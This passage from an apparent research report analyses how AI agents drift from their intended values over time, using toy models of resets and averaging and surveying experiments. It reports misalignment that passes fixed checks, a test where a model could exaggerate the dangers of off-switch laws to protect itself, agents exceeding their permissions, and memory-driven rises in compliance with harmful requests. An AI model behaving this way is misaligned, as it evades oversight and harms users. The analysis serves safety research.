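Undirected change might still lead towards misalignment if misaligned states greatly outnumber aligned ones. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) examines this idea as the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, enough modifications will generally misalign an aligned system, even if developers keep selecting for apparent alignment with fixed and unreliable measures. Here, "aligned" means conforming to the developer's specification.

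The argument begins with an analogy to heat. A warm pot in a cold room is a very specific arrangement of fast and slow molecules, and random motion destroys it. An aligned system is also in a specific configuration, so chaotic changes to its weights or memory will probably move it out of alignment.

The threshold model gives a similar result without the physics. Suppose agents drift independently on ten values instead of one, each with a spread of 10, and drift beyond 20 in either direction is harmful. On any single value, 4.55% of agents exceed the threshold, but 37% exceed it on at least one of the ten. With 50 values, 90% do, although all 50 population means are still at zero.

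An operator would notice and correct many of those agents, so the hypothesis must also explain why drift would favor misalignment that stays hidden. Clymer and colleagues point out that a system that is misaligned but passes every check is also in a highly specific configuration, so it is unclear why random change would lead from alignment to hidden misalignment more often than the reverse. Their possible answer is a counting argument that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. If so, in the space of all possible settings of a model's weights, the misaligned regions that perform about as well in training would be larger than the aligned ones.

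The relative size of the regions matters because it can affect how often agents move between them. If a fraction u of aligned agents becomes misaligned unnoticed at each step, and a fraction v of misaligned agents becomes aligned again, the misaligned share eventually settles at u/(u + v). That share is one half if u and v are equal, and 91% if u is ten times v. If agents followed an unbiased random walk for long enough to explore every region, the share of agents in each region would match its relative size. But that could take far longer than any agent is in service, and a restoring force would change the result. Clymer and colleagues add that, as far as they know, nobody has tested the empirical claims behind the counting argument.

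Even imperfect checks oppose this flow. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines a related question in reinforcement learning, whether grading errors only slow learning or can reverse its outcome. In terms of the Price equation, the answer depends on the sign of the covariance. Suppose that half of a fleet is aligned, that a check passes 90% of aligned agents and 60% of misaligned ones, and that the operator replaces the failures with copies of agents that passed. The aligned share rises from 50% to 60% in one round. The check would lower it only if misaligned agents passed more often than aligned ones. If both pass equally often, the covariance is zero, and u and v alone determine the outcome. As developers remove the misalignment that a fixed check can detect, a growing share of what remains is the kind it misses.

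#### The simulation

To see how fast this might happen, Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents. All began aligned, and each had its own probability of drifting and its own detectability. The aligned share fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of selection steps. Such a curve falls about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

The decline slows because selection also acts on the tendency to drift. It first removes agents that drift quickly, so the survivors are increasingly those that seldom drift, and the expected time until an agent drifts rises in proportion to the number of steps taken. The chance of drifting in step t is then roughly proportional to 1/t, and the sum of these chances grows like the logarithm of the number of steps.

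How soon the decline levelled off depended heavily on the starting population. When many agents had a drift probability near zero, they were soon selected. When few did, misalignment had more time to accumulate and become undetectable. Nobody knows how drift probabilities are distributed among real agents, so the simulation gives the shape of the curve but not its timescale.

A second toy model replaced selection among agents with gradual training of one system against a fixed check. The check became less reliable and alignment fell to zero unless degrading the check carried a large enough penalty. Such a penalty could arise in practice if the check relies on internal representations that the system also needs for its work.

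#### The fine-tuning test and the authors' verdict

Clymer and colleagues also tested the simplest part of the hypothesis, that systems drift into misalignment when nothing selects for alignment. They fine-tuned two models and measured misalignment with emails that set legal or honest conduct against self-preservation. In one, a policy team asks the model for arguments against a law requiring off-switches in AI systems. The model can give an accurate technical assessment or exaggerate the dangers to protect its freedom to operate. LLaMA-70B drifted little, while misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell. The hypothesis does not predict this reversal, and the researchers could not explain why the models differed. With so few runs, the reversal could also be noise.

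Later work with more trials suggests a restoring force. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* reports experiments in which models were fine-tuned repeatedly and scored for a chosen trait after each cycle. In one setting, the trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials (about 4%), and scores mostly decayed towards the initial model's level. The results were very sensitive to the set-up. In one case, using more data at the start turned growth into decay.

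Clymer and colleagues give further evidence against their own hypothesis. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received no training to be harmless or honest, so it should have been especially prone to coherent misalignment, yet its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. Most of the misalignment they had seen resembled characters from the training text or behaviour that reinforcement learning had rewarded, rather than goals that arose by chance. Reinforcement learning is selection with a direction, as in the arithmetic experiment.

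Checking may also improve faster than agents drift. A population of agents has been compared to a country whose citizens start out loyal and become rebels about once a decade, while the government spends a tenth of national income on finding rebels. Religions and ideologies have survived with far weaker means of preserving themselves.

In November 2025, they judged the hypothesis "probably false" for the agents of the time. They guessed that it would prove either inaccurate or unproblematic, but left open whether it might describe more powerful systems better. Redwood Research expects the related risk of misalignment spreading between deployed AIs to grow as the systems become more capable and developers give them persistent memory and continual learning.

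## What resets and averaging can remove in theory

The drift equation shows how much of each kind of drift an operator can remove by resetting agents or averaging their states. The examples below use the earlier fleet of 100 assistants, which start at 20 refunds. They have a trend of m = 0.1 per step, common shocks of c = 0.3 and idiosyncratic shocks of s = 1. The operator intervenes every T = 25 steps.

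### Full and partial resets

A full reset returns every agent to its release position, so no agent accumulates more than T steps of drift. Just before each reset, the trend has moved the mean by mT, or 2.5 refunds, common shocks have typically moved it by c√T, or 1.5, and the spread is s√T, or 5. These figures are the same at step 10,000 as at step 25, whereas without resets they would reach 10, 3 and 10 by step 100 and keep growing.

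This matters most for harms that begin at a threshold. If agents become harmful 20 points from release, as before, and there are no common shocks, about 2 in 10,000 are harmful just before a reset, compared with about 1,600 in 10,000 at step 100 without resets.

But the trend resumes at the first step after each reset. The offset climbs from 0 to 2.5 over the interval and averages mT/2, or 1.25. Random shocks cancel over many intervals, but the offsets due to the trend always have the same sign. Halving the interval halves the average offset but doesn't eliminate it. To eliminate it, the operator has to remove the cause of the trend, for example by no longer training on ratings that reward refunds.

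A partial reset moves each agent a fraction f of the way back, so that it keeps some of what it has learned. If the offset is x just before a reset, the reset leaves (1 − f)x and the next interval adds mT. The offset therefore settles where x = (1 − f)x + mT, which gives

x = mT/f

With f = 0.5, the offsets before successive resets are 2.5, 3.75, 4.4 and 4.7, and they approach 5. The same reasoning works for the variance V, except that shrinking every displacement by a factor of 1 − f shrinks the variance by (1 − f)². Setting V = (1 − f)²V + s²T gives

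V = s²T/(1 − (1 − f)²)

This is 33.3 for f = 0.5, so the spread settles at 5.8, only slightly more than the 5 under full resets. The typical deviation due to common shocks settles at 1.7.

Weak resets therefore control random drift much better than they control a trend. With f = 0.1, the offset before each reset is 25, ten times as large as under full resets, while the spread is 11.5, only 2.3 times as large. *Diffusion with Partial Resetting* (Tal-Friedman, Roichman and Reuveni, 2022) studies a randomly moving particle that repeatedly jumps part of the way back to its origin. It notes that each jump has the same effect as shortening the time for which the particle has been diffusing. A half reset cuts the variance to a quarter, and because variance is proportional to time, this is equivalent to cutting the diffusion time to a quarter. But it leaves half of the trend's accumulated movement.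 The paper also proves that partial resets of any strength keep the mean and variance finite, even for a particle with a steady drift. The restoring force described earlier is the case in which a small partial reset happens at every step.

### Re-aggregation

The trend and the common shocks are identical in every agent, so averaging the agents' states leaves both unchanged. Replacing each agent's state with the average removes only the differences between agents, reducing the spread to zero.

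Re-aggregation at step 100 therefore leaves the whole fleet at an expected 30 refunds, 10 more than at release. Averaging every 25 steps keeps the spread to about 5 at most, but the population mean follows the same path as it would without averaging.

When drift has a trend, regular averaging can eventually increase the share of harmful agents. With the same threshold and no common shocks, about 2% of a regularly averaged fleet is harmful at step 100, just before averaging, compared with 16% of a fleet left alone. At step 300, when the mean is 30 points from release, the figures are 98% and 72%. By then, the only harmless agents are those that have strayed from the mean, and averaging repeatedly moves them back to it.

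A larger fleet does not average away common shocks either, as the variance of the population mean showed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) expresses the same limit using the correlation ρ between agents' errors. If each error has variance σ², the variance of the average never falls below ρσ².

The floor can be very high when the agents are copies of one model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and the average of 30 answers from a typical model was worth between 1.08 and 1.31 independent answers, depending on the set-up. On each question, a model's errors varied almost independently around their average, so averaging the answers removed that variation but not the average error. Different models' errors on the same questions also had a correlation of roughly 0.65, which limits how much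 using different models would have helped. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) derives a similar floor for trading agents, whose shared mistakes can stop a market price from converging to an asset's true value. Both results concern errors in answers or trades, and the correlation between agents' value drift could be higher or lower.

All this assumes that a combined state behaves like the average of its parts. For weights, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues (2023), in *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, trained several image classifiers at once and either replaced all their weights with the average every few epochs (passes through the training data) or pushed each network slightly towards the average every ten training steps. Accuracy rose by up to 1.9 percentage points compared with networks trained separately. But the networks had to stay similar, and those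 that had evolved separately for a long time were harder to average. An operator who waits for a large spread before averaging may therefore find that averaging no longer works. Notes are even harder to average, because there is no obvious midpoint between a strict assistant's notebook and a generous one's. Someone has to choose what goes into the merged notebook, and that choice can itself move the mean.

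### Medians and the removal of outliers

An operator can protect the combined state from a few agents that deviate greatly from the rest by using the median, or by dropping the extremes before averaging. Suppose 95 assistants grant 20 refunds each and fraudsters have persuaded the other five to grant 100 each. The mean is 24, but the median is 20, and so is the mean without the five highest and five lowest values. If customer ratings have instead moved 99 assistants to 30 while one remains at 20, the median is 30, and a filter for outliers would discard the only assistant that has not drifted.

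*Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) analyses how much contamination an estimate can withstand. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that, if corrupted, can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. The mean of n values has a breakdown point of 1/n, since one bad value is enough, and the median has a breakdown point of 1/2. No estimate can exceed 1/2 if it is translation equivariant, meaning that adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate.

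A short argument in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* explains this limit. Suppose half of a fleet's agents move up by 10 refunds or, alternatively, the other half move down by 10. The two resulting fleets differ only by a shift of 10, so their estimates also differ by 10. At least one estimate must therefore be 5 or more away from the original fleet's estimate, and this minimum error grows with the shift.

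Translation equivariance also prevents these methods from reducing common drift, because a shift shared by all agents moves the mean, the median and the trimmed mean by its full amount. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves strong guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean when some of the machines training a model are faulty, but the guarantees assume that the other machines work correctly.

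An estimate's breakdown point can exceed 1/2 only if the estimate uses outside information. Davies and Gather point out that prior knowledge of the plausible range can raise it to 1. The refund company could, for example, refuse to install any combined state that grants fewer than 15 or more than 25 refunds. This would stop the trend at 25, but only because the company had fixed the range in advance. The rule therefore depends on a reference, as a reset does.

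### How often to reset

Frequent resets keep drift small, but each one costs something in computing, interruptions and lost learning. Let a reset cost C per agent, and let the harm at each step be k times the agent's squared displacement. (Here k is a price, not the restoring force of the earlier model.)

With idiosyncratic drift alone, the expected squared displacement is s²τ when τ steps have passed since the last reset. Summed over an interval of length T, this is about s²T²/2. The average cost per step is therefore C/T + ks²T/2, which is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + ks²/2, is zero:

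T = √(2C/(ks²))

With a trend alone, the squared displacement is m²τ², which sums to about m²T³/3. The average cost per step is C/T + km²T²/3, and it is lowest at

T = (3C/(2km²))^(1/3)

If C = 312.5 and k = 1, the best interval between resets is 25 steps for the idiosyncratic drift in the example and 36 for the trend. When both are combined with the common shocks, it is about 21. More burdensome resets (a larger C) justify a longer wait, but the effect is smaller for a trend because its harm grows with the square of the time since the last reset. Making C eight times as large would nearly triple the best interval for random drift but only double it for a trend.

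How often to reset also depends on the kind of harm. If only the fleet's average behaviour counts, as with a total refund bill, the relevant idiosyncratic variance is s²/N instead of s². In a fleet of 100, idiosyncratic drift alone would then justify a reset only every 250 steps.

A fixed cost per reset may be unrealistic, since an agent that has moved further may also have learned more. *The cost of stochastic resetting* (2023) examines costs that depend on the distance back to the starting point, for searches that resets help to finish sooner. A cost proportional to distance made less frequent resets optimal, a cost proportional to squared distance made no difference, and a cost that grew faster still made more frequent resets optimal. Adding a distance-dependent cost has the same effects on the optimal reset interval for idiosyncratic drift. The expected squared distance at a reset is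 s²T, so a quadratic cost has the same expected value per step at any interval. The expected distance grows only with √T, so a linear cost per step falls as the interval gets longer.

An operator who can measure the agents continually can act on those measurements instead of following a schedule. *Adaptive sampling for linear state estimation* (2009) proves that evenly spaced times are the best fixed schedule for sampling a random walk, and also studies schemes that take a sample whenever the signal has moved by a set amount. *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 2002) finds that, for some simple systems, acting when a measurement passes a limit works better than acting periodically.

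Resetting assistants based on their measured drift can work much better than resetting them on a fixed schedule. Suppose the operator resets an assistant whenever it is 5 refunds from its release position in either direction. Idiosyncratic drift takes 25 steps on average to carry it that far, so resets are no more frequent than on the fixed schedule, but the average squared displacement falls from 12.5 to 5²/6, or about 4.2. It falls because the operator no longer resets assistants that are still close to release, and resets the fast-moving ones sooner. This method requires accurate measurements. A test of 100 requests has a chance error of about 4 refunds, which would trigger many needless resets.

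### Resets at random times

Some resets follow no schedule, as when an assistant returns to its saved state only because a user happens to restart it. Physicists have studied this case in detail. Evans and Majumdar (2011), in *Diffusion with Stochastic Resetting*, analysed a particle that diffuses freely and jumps back to its starting point at a constant rate r. Without resets, the particle's position has a normal distribution that widens without limit. With them, the distribution settles into the fixed form

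p(x) = (α/2)·exp(−α|x|), where α = √(r/D)

D is the diffusion constant, which equals s²/2 in the drift model. *Experimental realization of diffusion with stochastic resetting* (2020) reports laboratory measurements that agree closely with this curve.

The curve has a sharp peak and thicker tails than a normal distribution. With one reset every 25 steps on average and no trend, its standard deviation is 5, the same as the spread just before a scheduled reset. Yet about 35 agents in 10,000 are more than 20 points from release at any moment, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 just before a scheduled reset. Most of those 35 have, by chance, gone much longer than 25 steps without a reset. Random timing also doubles the average offset due to a trend, from 1.25 to 2.5. A later review, *Stochastic Resetting and Applications* (Evans, Majumdar and Schehr, 2019), shows that the distribution may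 never settle if very long gaps between resets are too common. This could happen in a fleet where some users never restart their assistants.

Evans and Majumdar also derived an optimal reset rate, but their aim was to make a particle reach a target quickly. If the target is a harmful threshold, an operator wants the reverse. For a threshold L points away in one direction, the average time to the first crossing is

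(exp(αL) − 1)/r

With L = 20 and no trend, the average time to reach the threshold is about 7,100 steps when resets come every 25 steps on average. It falls to its minimum, about 1,200 steps, when they come every 315 steps. Without resets, the average is infinite, because some agents wander far in the harmless direction and take extremely long to return. Rare resets bring those agents back within reach of the threshold but do little to restrain the others. If movement in either direction is harmful, resets lengthen the average time however often they occur.

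Whether agents reset together also affects what an operator sees. *Effects of confinement in a Brownian gas with simultaneous stochastic resetting* (2026) explains that particles which never interact become strongly correlated if they all reset at the same random times. They all tend to be far from the origin when the last reset was long ago and close to the origin when it was recent. The correlation disappears among observations made equally long after a reset, so an operator looking for common drift should compare agents at a fixed time since their last reset. In *Tuning the strength of emergent correlations in a Brownian gas* (2026), a random batch of particles resets each time, and the size of the batch controls the strength of the correlation. Staggering resets can also steady the fleet's mean. If the company resets four of its 100 assistants at every step, the trend's contribution to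 the mean stays near 1.25 instead of repeatedly climbing to 2.5 and dropping back.

### Conditions for a reset to work

The formulas assume that the reference state is sound. If the released assistant was already 3 refunds too strict, every reset restores that error. In the debate experiment by Atif and colleagues, most of the simulated people failed to express their assigned values from the start, so a reset would not have fixed the problem.

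The reference state must also stay fixed. Suppose that every 25 steps the company restores the version from 10 steps earlier, as it might with rolling backups. Each interval adds 15 steps' worth of drift that no later restoration removes. The trend continues at 60% of its original speed, and just before the fourth restoration, at step 100, the fleet is 7 refunds above its level at release.

Evans and colleagues describe a random walker that sometimes returns to the position it held at a randomly chosen past time. The variance of its position keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of time. With unit steps and a return every 25 steps on average, the typical displacement is about 7 at step 100 and 13 at step 10,000. If returns are strongly weighted towards recent positions, the variance grows in proportion to time, as in an ordinary random walk.

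Restoring the best version so far can be worse than never resetting. The same review covers a walker that has no trend but sometimes returns to the highest position it has reached. If it has a 4% chance of returning at each step it spends below that maximum, the maximum rises by about 0.12 per step, slightly faster than the trend in the example. A company that always restored its highest-rated assistant could turn random drift into a similar trend toward generosity if more generous assistants received better ratings.

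A reset must also restore every layer that has changed. The coding agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) starts a new session every hour but keeps its memory files, and five minutes before each new session it receives a message to update them. These resets are meant to keep the agent active, and they would not undo drift stored in the files. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent still differed from its original state when its prompt was restored but its memory was not cleared.

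Missing a layer is more serious than partially resetting every layer. If each reset removes 70% of all drift, the trend's offset before each reset settles at 2.5/0.7, or about 3.6 refunds. But if each reset fully clears the layers that hold 70% of the drift and skips the rest, the remaining 30% keeps accumulating. Immediately after a reset, the offset is 3 refunds at step 100 and 30 at step 1,000.

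Even a complete reset of an agent achieves little if the cause of its drift persists outside it. Suppose that a shared memory store holds the fleet's lessons from 100 steps, and that each assistant closes a tenth of its remaining gap to the store's position at every step. An assistant fully reset from 30 refunds to 20 would regain more than half of the lost 10 within seven steps and 9.3 within 25. The operator would also have to clean the store or keep the agents from reading it.

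Finally, the loss of useful learning has to be tolerable. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing two matched agents, one that keeps its memory and one that is reset, to isolate the effect of accumulated memory on performance. An operator could use the difference in performance to estimate part of C.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the loss from resetting image classifiers that keep adapting to gradually changing distortions. Full resets at fixed intervals kept the classifiers from collapsing into predicting only a few classes, but accuracy dropped after each reset. They instead triggered a reset when predictions became unusually concentrated, restored only the layers nearest the output, and added a mechanism to recover important knowledge. With one adaptation method, accuracy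 on the hardest test rose from 15.4% to 22.2%. In a separate comparison on one version of that test, using only full resets reduced accuracy from 21.4% to 16.0%.

Value drift may not be concentrated in the layers nearest the output, so the choice of which layers to reset might not carry over to language agents. The trigger would also need to change, because it compares the current concentration with its own running average. A slow trend could raise both together without ever triggering a reset.

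The table shows the amount of each kind of drift at step 100, just before the operator applies the remedy for the fourth time. The half-reset values are the levels at which drift eventually settles.

| Remedy every 25 steps | Trend: offset of the mean | Common shocks: typical deviation of the mean | Idiosyncratic shocks: spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, still growing | 3, still growing | 10, still growing |
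| Full reset to release | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Half reset towards release | 5 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Restoring the version from 10 steps earlier | 7, still growing | 2.5, still growing | 8.4, still growing |
| Re-aggregation by mean | 10, still growing | 3, still growing | 5, then 0 after averaging |
| Re-aggregation by median, which also resists a deviant minority | 10, still growing | 3, still growing | 5, then 0 after combining |

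## Experiments on agents that learn separately

Averaging removes only the differences between agents, while resets temporarily limit every kind of drift. To choose between them, an operator needs to know how agents drift when they share neither a memory store nor weight updates. A direct test would release many copies of one agent, give each its own users and memory, repeatedly test them all for the same values, and then repeat the whole experiment. Published experiments each do part of this. Those that test an agent before and after it learns mostly find drift in one direction, towards carrying out requests it would once have refused. They provide much less evidence of how far copies of one agent drift apart, because most follow a single agent per model.

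### Variation in a model that is not learning

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently twice in a row without having changed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error comes from this randomness. They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

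error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance. The questions covered science, software repair and AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer a model reasoned, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest.

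These results do not measure drift, so they do not show that drift is mostly idiosyncratic. Hägele and colleagues resampled a fixed model, so every attempt began from the same state and no answer affected later ones. The variance of such noise is the same after 100 days as after one, whereas the variance of a random walk would be 100 times as large. In the drift equation, this noise is part of the measurement error, not s. It becomes drift only if the agent saves the result. For example, if an assistant grants an unusual refund by chance and then notes how pleased the customer was, the note can make it more likely to grant similar refunds later.

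An unchanging model can also make systematic errors. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" differently, to mean an agent exceeding its permissions during a multi-step task. Each model attempted the same tasks four times, and its overall failure rate barely varied between runs. On tasks where a model overstepped at least once, it did so in 83–86% of its attempts on average. Someone who first tested a fleet six months after release could mistake a fault like this for common drift, even if every copy had it from the start.

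#### Drift within a conversation

A model rereads the earlier turns of a conversation before each reply, so one departure from its instructions could lead to more. *Drift No More?* tests whether this happens. In one experiment, models had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone while the user pressed for a more conversational style. The researchers measured each model's distance from GPT-4.1, which served as an example of good behaviour. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word. Over eight turns, the distance fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing.

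The researchers estimated this resting level by plotting each change in distance against the distance before it and fitting a line to the points. When the user repeated the original instructions at set points in the conversation, the resting level of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6. The researchers conclude that reminders can control drift.

The fitted lines give this conclusion little support. The resting level of the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. An eight-turn conversation contains only seven changes, which is very few for fitting a line. Measurement noise can also look like a restoring force. Noise alone would give a slope of −1 and a line that accounts for half the variance in the changes. Without reminders, LLaMA-3.1-70B had a slope of −1.05 and its line accounted for 49% of the variance, almost exactly what noise would produce.

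The slope for LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that a distance 1 point above the resting level of 17.6 would be followed by one 1.44 points below it, and then by one about 2.1 points above it. The distance would swing more and more widely and never settle. A second experiment, in which models played customers of a shop or an airline, gives better evidence that reminders work. Reminders reduced the average distance by 6% to 12% in all three models tested.

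Even a reliable estimate of how far agents drift would not show whether they drift in the same direction. Nothing in these experiments lasted beyond the conversation, so they also do not show what happens to an agent that keeps notes for later conversations.

### What ordinary experience does to refusals

Agents that do keep notes have changed more consistently. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a memory filled with experience of harmless jobs, such as navigating websites or doing chores in a simulated home. The models' weights never changed, but their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out, rose in every comparison.

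| Model | Browser requests, before → after (%) | Other web requests (%) | Household requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
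| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All the models learned from the same kinds of task through the same software, so the 21 rises are not independent evidence. But a control experiment rules out the possibility that a longer prompt merely distracted the models. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of equal length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful browser requests, compared with 37% with no memory and 51% with the stored experience.

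Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the entries responsible described how to complete a task but not when to stop. The more entries an agent retrieved, the less safe it became, even though each was harmless by itself. In a version where agents kept adding to their memory as they worked, the attack success rate jumped early and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level.

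The direction of this drift depends on the work the agents do. When agents also received harmful requests and stored examples of refusing them, their safety declined less, but they began to refuse harmless requests too. A fleet whose members all do ordinary office work might share a trend towards compliance, while an assistant that often receives abusive requests could drift towards refusal. Zhao and colleagues did not give copies of one model different histories, so their results bear on the trend m but provide no estimate of s.

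### Sudden and gradual change

The coding agent whose refusals fell by 45 percentage points in the experiment by Shao and colleagues also produced working harmful code more often. Its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This rate rose less than refusals fell because many of the requests the agent no longer refused did not lead to working harmful code. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, the attack success rate fell to 13.1% and refusals recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%. The experiment followed one agent through one series of jobs, so it can't show whether another copy would have changed as much.

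In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short work histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with past actions and the feedback they had received. Seven models then faced a new request in which the action with the best record would harm the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent with a record of good feedback for reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. The models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. The researchers designed these histories to mislead, so the figure measures how susceptible the models are to misleading histories.

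They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated rounds, and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

Luck determines when an agent has such an experience, but every agent that has it learns the same lesson. Suppose each assistant in a fleet has a 1% chance per round of learning this lesson, after which it permanently grants 30 refunds instead of 20. After 69 rounds, half the assistants have moved, so the population mean is 25 and the spread is 5. After 300 rounds, 95% have moved, the mean is 29.5 and the spread has shrunk to 2.2. At round 69 the assistants seem to be drifting apart, although all of them will eventually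 reach 30. Averaging them at that point would make every assistant grant 25, and the next high rating for a refund would push them up again.

Retraining produced a smoother decline in safety. Shao and colleagues had two models set themselves coding problems and train on the solutions for 200 steps. In tests every ten steps, the share of safe responses fell gradually, even though the training data the models wrote contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short course of safety training afterwards reversed little of this decline, raising the share of safe responses in one model only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

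### Comparing learners with copies that do not learn

A before-and-after test can't separate the effects of learning from chance differences between two runs. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each learning agent with a copy that could not update itself. Both worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files of emails, calendars, bank details, health records and similar material. The learners first did ordinary jobs that rewarded thoroughness or speed, and could rewrite their instructions, their way of handling memory or their tools. They then received requests where being thorough or fast might do harm. For instance, combining a user's calendar with insurance records is helpful before a medical appointment, but the agent should not send the result to the user's employer.

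The learners failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the non-learners failed none, but the zero comes from how the researchers chose the tests. A program revised each request up to five times, searching for a version that the learner failed and its non-learning counterpart passed. Across all the versions tried, learners failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and non-learners failed 833 (24%). This gap of 8 percentage points is a much better estimate of the effect of learning than the 44-point gap on the selected tests. It may still overstate the effect in everyday use, because the program was searching for requests that cause trouble.

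Within pairs, only the learner failed on 514 versions, and only the non-learner failed on 242. If learning had changed the agents at random, with no tendency towards safety or harm, the two numbers would have been about equal, so learning made failure more likely overall. The learner was still the safer agent in about a third of the disagreements. Some of those cases will be sampling noise, and others may be real improvements.

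The failure rate on the selected tests varied by model too, from 30% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 61% for Kimi K2.5. It also varied with which part of the agent could change, and the rate was highest, at 56%, for agents that could rewrite their tools. One agent, for example, wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Das and colleagues attribute the failures to the learning process as a whole. To attribute a failure to a particular tool or note, they would need to compare the agent with a copy that differed only in that item.

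*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that research has not established how often agents drift when nobody attacks them. It recommends a supply of harmless experience, a fixed set of safety tests, and a record of which lessons the agent kept, rejected or never saw. Zhao and colleagues met the first two conditions. The requests in SEABENCH came from a search for failures, so they are better suited to showing that harmful drift can happen than to estimating how often it does.

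### Stable individuals in a shifted population

The debates simulated by Atif and colleagues seem at first to show a strong trend across the population, even though few individuals drifted. Each simulated person had a separate memory and took part in about six conversations. Under the stricter of two criteria, 1.9% of them drifted when GPT-4o played the roles, 3.9% with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B. With all three models, however, the population ended closer to "Survival" values, which put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. The share of people who were both traditional and survival-oriented was 10.3% in the assigned profiles and ended at 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma.

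But these figures compare the final profiles with the assigned ones, and more than half of the simulated people had failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations. Drift can explain only a small part of the change. Even if everyone who drifted had moved into the traditional and survival-oriented group, drift would account for 1.9 of the 8.1 percentage points that the group gained with GPT-4o, 3.9 of the 26.9 with Gemini and 6.4 of the 28.9 with Gemma.

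This limit is approximate. Atif and colleagues measured drift by comparing each person's first two conversations with the whole history. Because the history includes those two conversations, the comparison understates later changes. An AI judge also assigned the values, and the researchers treat the percentages as rough estimates. Still, most of the shift was probably there from the start. The models share a bias towards Survival values when they play these roles.

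A smaller test with 82 simulated people supports the same conclusion. When the researchers removed details such as age, religion and occupation and left only the assigned values, the share who expressed those values from the start rose from 44% to 71% with GPT-4o and from 45% to 68% with Gemini. The movement towards Survival values remained, and drift was still rare. The simulated people talked in pairs and could influence one another, so they were not fully separate learners.

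### Experience that pulls agents apart

Private memories can also push agents in different directions. In the experiment by Dabas and colleagues, stored user preferences, including thrift, impatience and tolerance of risk, distorted tool settings, and the direction of the distortion depended on the preference. The effect persisted with three widely used memory systems. Inside the models, a stored preference acted much like an explicit instruction to behave that way.

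Because a user's preferences are fairly constant, such memories would make each assistant drift steadily in its own direction instead of following a random walk. In a fleet with many kinds of user, this would increase the spread of values across assistants, but the mean would move only if most users leaned the same way.

*OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents that ran continuously for months. In early April, the texts that the agents wrote on their own initiative were almost impossible to tell apart. By mid-May each agent's writing formed a distinct cluster, and remained so through June. The agents' messages in their shared chat stayed alike, so a test of the chat alone would have missed the divergence. The clusters reflect the content and style of the writing, and may have little to do with values. The developers also changed the system several times, for example by removing instructions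 that discouraged autonomy, so private experience may not be the only cause of the divergence.

### Why separate learners may move alike

Agents with separate memories usually still share a base model, which can give their changes a common direction. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models each revised their own prompts in nine separate runs. The study measured the overlap between each pair of final prompts as the number of values that appeared in both divided by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models.

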